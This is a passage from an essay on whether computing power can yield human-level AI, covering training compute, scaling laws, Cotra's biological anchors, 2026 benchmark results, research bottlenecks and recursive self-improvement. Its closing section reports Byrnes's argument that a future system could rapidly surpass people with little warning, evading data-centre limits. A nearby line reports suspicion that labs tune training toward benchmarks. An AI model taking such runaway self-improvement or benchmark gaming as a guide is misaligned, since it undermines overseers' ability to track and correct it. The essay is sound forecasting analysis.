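| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Some of these figures are little better than guesses. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on comments by Anthropic that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

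In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there have probably been larger runs since, but developers rarely publish the figures.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, training compute passed that of one human lifetime somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training Grok 4 took more than a lifetime's compute even if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s. It would fall far short only if the highest estimates are right, such as the one based on modelling every neuron as its own deep network.

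The comparison is unfair in both directions. A brain uses much of its computing for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and a language model does none of that. But a newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers.

### How errors fall as models grow

During training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Researchers have found that the average loss on new text follows a simple formula, which Ho and colleagues extended to measure algorithmic progress:

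L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411 and b = 0.28. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each parameter is used in about two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

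DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text, with roughly the same compute. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93. This is only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla got about 67% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

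The returns diminish quickly. Halving the loss due to limited model size takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the loss due to limited text takes about 12 times as many tokens. Doing both takes over 90 times the compute.

The formula also leaves out most of what people want to know about a model. It gives the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens in a mathematical proof are easy to predict even for a model that could never have found the proof. It doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss, and no particular loss corresponds to human-level intelligence. It assumes that the quality of the text is fixed. It covers only the initial training on text, whereas developers now train models further by rewarding correct answers and let them reason at length before replying.

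Loss is still useful for tracking progress. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published its models' improvement in perplexity over time in November 2026 and suggested using perplexity to measure the pace of AI development. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. It is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7.

### One design at eight sizes

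Developers can build the same language model at several sizes and give each version the same training, an experiment zoologists can't run with animal brains. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each.

One test was arithmetic, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Nobody had programmed the models to add. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time and got nearly all harder sums wrong. The largest got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones.

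Later researchers pointed out that such jumps can look more sudden than they are. A sum counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong, so a model that steadily gets better at each digit may seem to fail completely and then suddenly succeed. But the larger model could still do something the smaller one couldn't, and they differed only in size and the extra compute that size requires. This is good evidence that processing power produces new abilities in a design that can learn.

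### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to work out how much further this could go. Her report forecasts when someone will be able to afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy. It has three main steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.
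2. Forecast how fast "effective compute" will grow. This is the money spent on training, multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.
3. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

The lifetime anchor is the calculation above, about 10^24 FLOP before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children.

The neural network anchors assume a model that needs about as much compute to run as a brain does but learns the way artificial networks do, needing more training examples as it gets larger. The total training compute then depends on the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Training needs roughly 10^30 FLOP if the horizon is seconds, and something like 10^36 if it is years, because each example then takes millions of times longer to run.

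The evolution anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Cotra counted about 10^21 animals alive at a time, nearly all of them tiny worms, at 10^4 FLOP/s each for 10^16 seconds, which makes 10^41 FLOP. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, gives 10^45, but these assumptions multiply out to 10^41.)

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a forecast centred on the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten blames the forecast's error mainly on its estimate of compute growth. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox checked this against Epoch AI's data in 2025 and found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

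The effect is easy to see with constant growth from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020:

| Anchor | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 | 2021 | 2020 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 2037 | 2029 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 2042 | 2032 |
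| Evolution | 10^41 | 2051 | 2037 |

(These are not Cotra's dates. Hers were later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training took up a noticeable share of the economy.)

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to improve by 30% a year, and the figure turned out to be about 200%. Over ten years, that means a 59,000-fold gain instead of a 14-fold one. She had started from the finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year, but lowered the rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a broad ability than a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With Epoch AI's numbers in place of the old ones, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030.

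### Do brains tell us anything about programs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the whole method in 2021. He said brains and programs use computing so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. In his view, evolution's 10^41 FLOP went into blind trial and error, which an engineer has no reason to repeat. He thought a machine might need far less computing than any anchor if its designers had the right idea, and that no amount would be enough if they didn't. He also expected someone to find a new approach before the 2050s, because so many people would be looking for one.

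Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors are most useful as a rough upper bound. If the world will soon be able to afford even wasteful ways of producing intelligence, then very late dates are unlikely, whatever the best method turns out to be. This use of the numbers is reasonable and doesn't require brains and programs to work alike.

According to Astral Codex Ten, events have mostly supported Cotra's method. Progress since 2020 has come from more compute and steadily better use of it, and no discovery has made the old measurements meaningless. The closest to such a discovery was models that reason before they answer, which arrived around 2024. The essay also credits Yudkowsky, who argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because someone would replace them. The first possibility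 now looks likely.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended almost entirely on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. The table partly supports this. If growth continues long enough, it reaches every anchor, even the absurdly large one based on worms, so the date depends more on the growth rate than on the biology. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thought she should have treated the growth rates as uncertain instead of giving each a single value.

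It is too early to say that the anchors were right, because nobody has built the system whose training they are supposed to measure. A forecast of 2030 that matches current opinion is only consistent with other forecasts. But the lifetime anchor has already proved far too low for the methods developers have used. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms improved threefold a year for five years. That is 100,000 times the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 can't do everything a thirty-year-old can.

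### Mathematics, puzzles and software

The strongest result is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct a day later. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi.

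Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had done.

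No model could have memorised this proof, because nobody had written it. By the standard applied to animals, producing it counts as understanding. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't count against the claim that Claude can reason.

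Progress on abstract puzzles has been even faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 99.9% for its new model. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that score only with software that manages the model's memory using a method OpenAI designed. With the foundation's standard software, the model scored 62.7%. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point gap comes from how the system around it was organised. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* also warns that results depend on how each system is set up.

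The research group METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have already done and measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, though METR cautions that measurements this high are noisy.

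The longest horizons are hard to interpret. METR has few tasks that the best models can't do, so its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

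### Failing at ordinary work

A machine that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still fall short of what an employer expects in an office job. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model sets a new standard in complex professional work. The same day, Epoch AI published a test of that model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four others on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee. In October, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had found that leading models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at the more open-ended parts of a job.

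Other tests give similar results:

- The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on 15.8% of them, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. The best system at the test's release managed 2.5%. The Decoder notes that each project had up to 24 hours of computing time and a second AI agent to criticise the work.
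- On a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%, according to The Decoder. The stronger models met the obvious requirements and missed details that they could have found only by combining several documents.
- OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. So on more than a third of the questions it was wrong at least once.

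Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that we should expect these failures, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts had predicted. Lee makes a related point about jobs, where tasks depend on other people, the goal may change halfway, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good.

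The best language models now outperform nearly everyone in formal mathematics. But human-level intelligence has to cover the whole range of what people can do, and models that can't yet replace an ordinary research employee are not yet at human level. Their scores are rising so quickly, though, that any particular failure is probably not a permanent limit.

### A hundred million words

By age 13, a child has heard fewer than about 100 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. The child can hold a conversation, follow a story and learn the rules of a new game in an afternoon.

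In the formula for loss, a child's 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) give a loss due to limited text of 411/(1.3 × 10^8)^0.28, or about 2.2. Even an infinitely large model would then have a loss of 3.9 and a perplexity of nearly 50, far worse than Chinchilla's 7. If the formula held, no amount of extra processing power could make up the difference. It probably doesn't hold exactly here, because Hoffmann and colleagues used at least several billion tokens and mostly showed the model each text only once. A developer with little text can train a model on it many times, which helps up to a point.

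One reply is that children learn from more than words. Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, which is more than 15 trillion tokens of text contain. But most of this is repetition, because each moment of vision looks much like the last. Children born blind still learn to talk and reason well.

Another reply is that evolution did part of the learning in advance. It must have done some, since a chimpanzee brought up in a human home doesn't learn to talk. But the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, and a brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genes can't list the strength of each connection. At most they can specify a good arrangement and a good way of learning, which would make them an example of the right program.

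The brain's size may help too, because larger models tend to learn more from each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, whose Chinese developer published its size in 2025, has a trillion. A brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as Kimi K2 has parameters, though a synapse may store less than a parameter does. However, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model makes the best use of its training compute when it has about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For 100 trillion parameters, that would be 2 × 10^15 tokens, millions of times more than anyone hears. People therefore learn with a very large network and little data, conditions in which today's methods work badly.

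The brain also does far more computing per word. If a child's brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10^15 for every word the child hears. Training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per word, over a thousand times less. Most of the child's computing has nothing to do with words. Still, children may learn from so few words partly because they think about them so much, and developers could try to get the same advantage by using more processing power.

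Models are also poor at learning after their training ends. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. A person would probably improve with practice, but as of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models did. They can use information in their prompt, but playing more games doesn't change their parameters.

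The BabyLM competition directly tests how much a better method could achieve. Since 2023 its organisers have asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears. In the first year the best entries did better on the organisers' tests, which included many on grammar, than some models trained on trillions of words. The teams behind these entries had changed the network's design and trained it on the same text many times. So a machine can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears. But no model trained on so little text can yet reason about unfamiliar problems as a 13-year-old can, however much computing power was used to train it.

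## What limits the AI laboratories: chips, data or ideas?

One H100 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. Epoch AI puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. It estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of two to three million H100s. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

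A company with that many chips could probably run a human-level program if it had one. But it might still lack the computing power to find one, as the discovery claim suggests, or it might lack the data or ideas.

### What the laboratories do with their chips

Before a laboratory trains a model for release, it tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains other models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on the final training runs that produced their released models.

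| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from rough figures for the rental price of a chip and the fraction of its peak speed achieved in training. The final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. The percentages also measure money rather than FLOP, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

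Even so, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than training the models they released. If researchers could tell good ideas from bad ones just by thinking, OpenAI wouldn't need to spend nine dollars on experiments and other preparation for every dollar it spends on a final training run. This supports Moravec's view that computing power helps people find the right programs. But it doesn't show how much each additional dollar achieved, and a rich laboratory may run experiments of little value because it can afford to.

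Users compete with researchers for a laboratory's chips. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Anthropic has been looking for more compute because demand for its models is growing, and now rents some from SpaceX. A laboratory may therefore be short of chips because its products are popular, so a shortage is weak evidence about what limits its research.

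### Researchers and chips as two inputs

Hanson complained in 1998 that Moravec had no formula for how much progress a given mix of researchers and machines would produce. Economists now use formulas like this one:

Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. Each is measured relative to today's level, so they all start at 1. The number r describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows:

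| Research labour | Output if they substitute poorly (r = −1) | Output if they substitute well (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited |

With r = −1, ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output. Adding researchers can never more than double output, because they have ideas faster than the chips can test them. With r = 0.5, ten times the labour gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3 times the output, and adding more labour can raise output without limit. That could happen if extra researchers designed better experiments or learned as much from smaller ones.

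Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which is 0.5 when r = −1 and 2 when r = 0.5. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research output. This matters more now that AI systems can do some of the research, because a laboratory could soon have far more research labour than it could hire.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over those years. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two must be easy to substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, which means that laboratories use about 28% more compute per researcher when salaries rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. With this value in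 the formula above, ten times the labour would give about 4.6 times the output.

This treats a FLOP as equally useful for research in every year, which may be wrong. If a laboratory has ten times as much compute for experiments as before, but its best model also takes ten times as much to train, it can't run any more experiments at the size of its best model than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments relative to the size of the best models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

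The data can't show which estimate is better. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

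The ratio is also doubtful. According to the press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, but Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs cost only about $500 million. Most of the "training" must therefore have been experiments or other preparation. A wrong ratio would matter only if the true one had changed over time, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. When they use a different method, it falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

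Later work hasn't resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this possibility out of its model.

### Could AI researchers speed up AI research?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu worked on both papers. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in chips or human staff, simply because better models help to build better models. This happens if

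return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

One estimate of the return to research compares progress in algorithms with the growth of the effort behind it. Ho and colleagues found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. The laboratories' research inputs also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

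Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if each point raised productivity by the same percentage, that would be about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimate their productivity gain, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

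The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If they became ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and the other numbers stayed the same, the return to research would be about 2.1. Each point would then need to add only about 7%, and the engineers' estimate is higher than that.

A shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration. The most valuable improvements in language models so far work better at larger scale, and automated researchers might find many more of these than anyone has the chips to use. But Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories may have found these improvements because they were buying ever more chips. A laboratory that couldn't buy more would have a reason to look for other kinds.

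AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training depends on two processes that each take half the compute. If AI researchers cut the compute for one of them a hundredfold and can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip running one of these systems can't run an experiment at the same time, so research labour and experiments increasingly draw on the same supply of compute.

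### How fast can the supply of chips grow?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they use, and a new factory takes years to build. When memory makers moved more of their production to AI in late 2025, the price of ordinary computer memory rose steeply.

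Electricity is another limit. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so it takes about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, to run 700,000 of them. A new data centre may have to wait years for a connection to the grid. In 2024 xAI avoided much of this delay by using an old factory in Memphis and generating some of the power with gas turbines, and it installed 100,000 chips there in 122 days. Local opposition to data centres is also growing, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

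Cost may become the hardest limit. If OpenAI's compute budget tripled every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, over 4% of today's American economy.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. So within a few years, a developer with enough money could find out what several hundred times more compute achieves.

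### Running out of text

Another Epoch AI study from 2024 estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all of it should have 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times as much as Grok 4 took. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that point around the start of 2028.

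Laboratories can delay this. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Careful filtering also helps, though Cunningham and colleagues think that is probably a one-time gain.

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its scores. Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* is a November 2025 interview with Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He says reinforcement learning takes so much compute because a model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and get only one score at the end. Judging by what people were posting online, he thought laboratories were already spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on the initial training on text.

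Sutskever thinks models would learn more efficiently if they had a sense of how well they were doing before they finished a task, which researchers call a value function. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. He adds that models could learn all the same things without a value function, but more slowly. In this case, more processing power could make up for a worse method.

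Compute can replace human text only where a machine can mark the answers. Lean can check a proof, and running a program can show whether it works, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a report is useful to the person who asked for it. Laboratories also have to choose which problems to train on, and Sutskever suspects they choose ones similar to the benchmarks they want to do well on.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first. This would help to explain why the models can do research mathematics but fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

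### Is more compute enough, with steady refinement?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks clever new methods matter much less than people expect. He wrote this in 2017 and said in February 2026 that he still believed it. In his view, progress depends mainly on the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that still works at large scale. He therefore expects models to keep improving across a wide range of tasks without a fundamentally new design.

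The results of 2026 mostly fit this. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within six months, and models could complete increasingly long software tasks. Developers still built all of the leading systems by training large neural networks on text and then rewarding them for correct answers.

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI got a better model by using its compute differently. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again, while OpenAI's total spending kept growing throughout.

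It's also hard to say what would count as a new idea. Training models to reason at length before they answer has made a big difference since 2024. Amodei can call this another training goal that works at large scale, while someone who thinks ideas matter can call it a breakthrough. If a large increase in compute brought little improvement even on tasks with good data, that would be clear evidence against him, but nobody has reported such a case.

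### Sutskever on the shortage of ideas

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Scaling suited companies because they could buy more chips and data and be confident of getting a better model. He thinks it also led them all to do the same thing, so there are now more companies than ideas. In his opinion, 100 times more compute would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

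Sutskever argues that compute is no longer the main constraint, and he points to how little of it earlier breakthroughs used. AlexNet used two graphics processors. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he says is equivalent to about two of today's. He accepts that compute was the main constraint in the 1990s, when researchers had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly.

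Patel objected that transformers didn't become famous immediately. Other researchers adopted them as they succeeded with more and more compute, so he asked how a small laboratory with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that larger companies spend much of their compute on serving users and divide the rest among many projects, so SSI's research budget is closer to theirs than it looks. He thought SSI had enough compute to show whether its approach worked.

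In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to give SSI access to about ten times as much compute, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports. Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". This is consistent with his long-standing view that more compute helps to build the best system once someone has the right idea. But SSI hadn't released any notable models or papers by then, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had found such an idea.

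Many investors are also betting on new ideas. The Economist counted 29 new research laboratories that had raised a combined $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

Sutskever thinks the missing idea concerns how well models generalise. People need far less data than models and learn more reliably from it. Evolution might explain this for seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well. He concludes that people must have a better way of learning in general. He says he has opinions about what it is, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail.

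He says one possible obstacle is that human neurons might do more computing than we think. If it really takes a seven-layer network to imitate a neuron, people may learn well partly because they have far more processing power than our machines, and a better algorithm alone would not be enough.

After the interview, Sutskever clarified that current methods will keep improving without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This clarification makes his prediction harder to test, because the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't contradict it. The models' failures at open-ended work and poor learning from repeated games are the kind of weakness he described. If models overcome these problems with current methods and more compute, he was wrong. But laboratories keep their methods secret, so it may be hard to tell whether they succeeded through more compute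 or a new idea.

### LeCun and Sutton on language models

Yann LeCun, whose group trained the digit-reading network of 1989, thinks language models have the wrong design. He argues that text describes only a small part of what people know about the world, and that a system which produces one token after another can't plan properly. He ran AI research at Meta for years and left at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that is trying another approach.

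One of his arguments assumes that each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and that the model can never recover. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. But models now write far longer chains of reasoning and still reach correct answers, because they can correct mistakes as they go. Their results in mathematics, where a single uncorrected error can ruin an answer, are strong evidence against this argument.

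Success in mathematics doesn't refute LeCun's separate claim about the physical world. He wants models to learn from video by predicting what will happen next in general terms rather than pixel by pixel. In 2025 his team at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After training on only 62 more hours of recordings from robots, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. This is encouraging for LeCun, but the task is simple, and success at it is far from showing that his approach leads to human-level intelligence.

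Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a well-known case for the importance of compute in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs for chess, Go, speech and vision, and that each time, general methods that could use more compute eventually did better. People who favour scaling often cite the essay in support of language models.

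Sutton himself doubts that language models are a good example of the bitter lesson. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal of their own by which to check whether they are right. He predicts that systems which learn continually from their own actions will overtake them, because these can gather unlimited data while the supply of human text runs out. That would repeat the bitter lesson, because researchers would again have relied too much on human knowledge, this time in the form of text.

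He also said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top. On this view, the difference between people and other mammals is small compared with the abilities that all mammals share and machines lack.

The success of reinforcement learning since 2024 supports Sutton's point about experience. But it was applied to language models that had already learned a great deal from text, which Sutton had denied was a good place to start. His argument about continual learning is stronger, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes unconfirmed claims that SSI has a model whose parameters change as it reads. If this works on real tasks, a language model will have overcome one of Sutton's objections.

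### Byrnes and the gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects human-level intelligence to need very little hardware. He thinks most of the human cortex runs one general learning algorithm, which researchers haven't yet discovered, and that language models work in a fundamentally different way. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of the time could run a human-level program at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the program efficient.

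In a 2025 essay, "Foom & Doom", he argued that after a system of this kind first did something impressive, it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it much more capable than people. He added that language models would give little warning of this, and that limiting large data centres might not prevent it.

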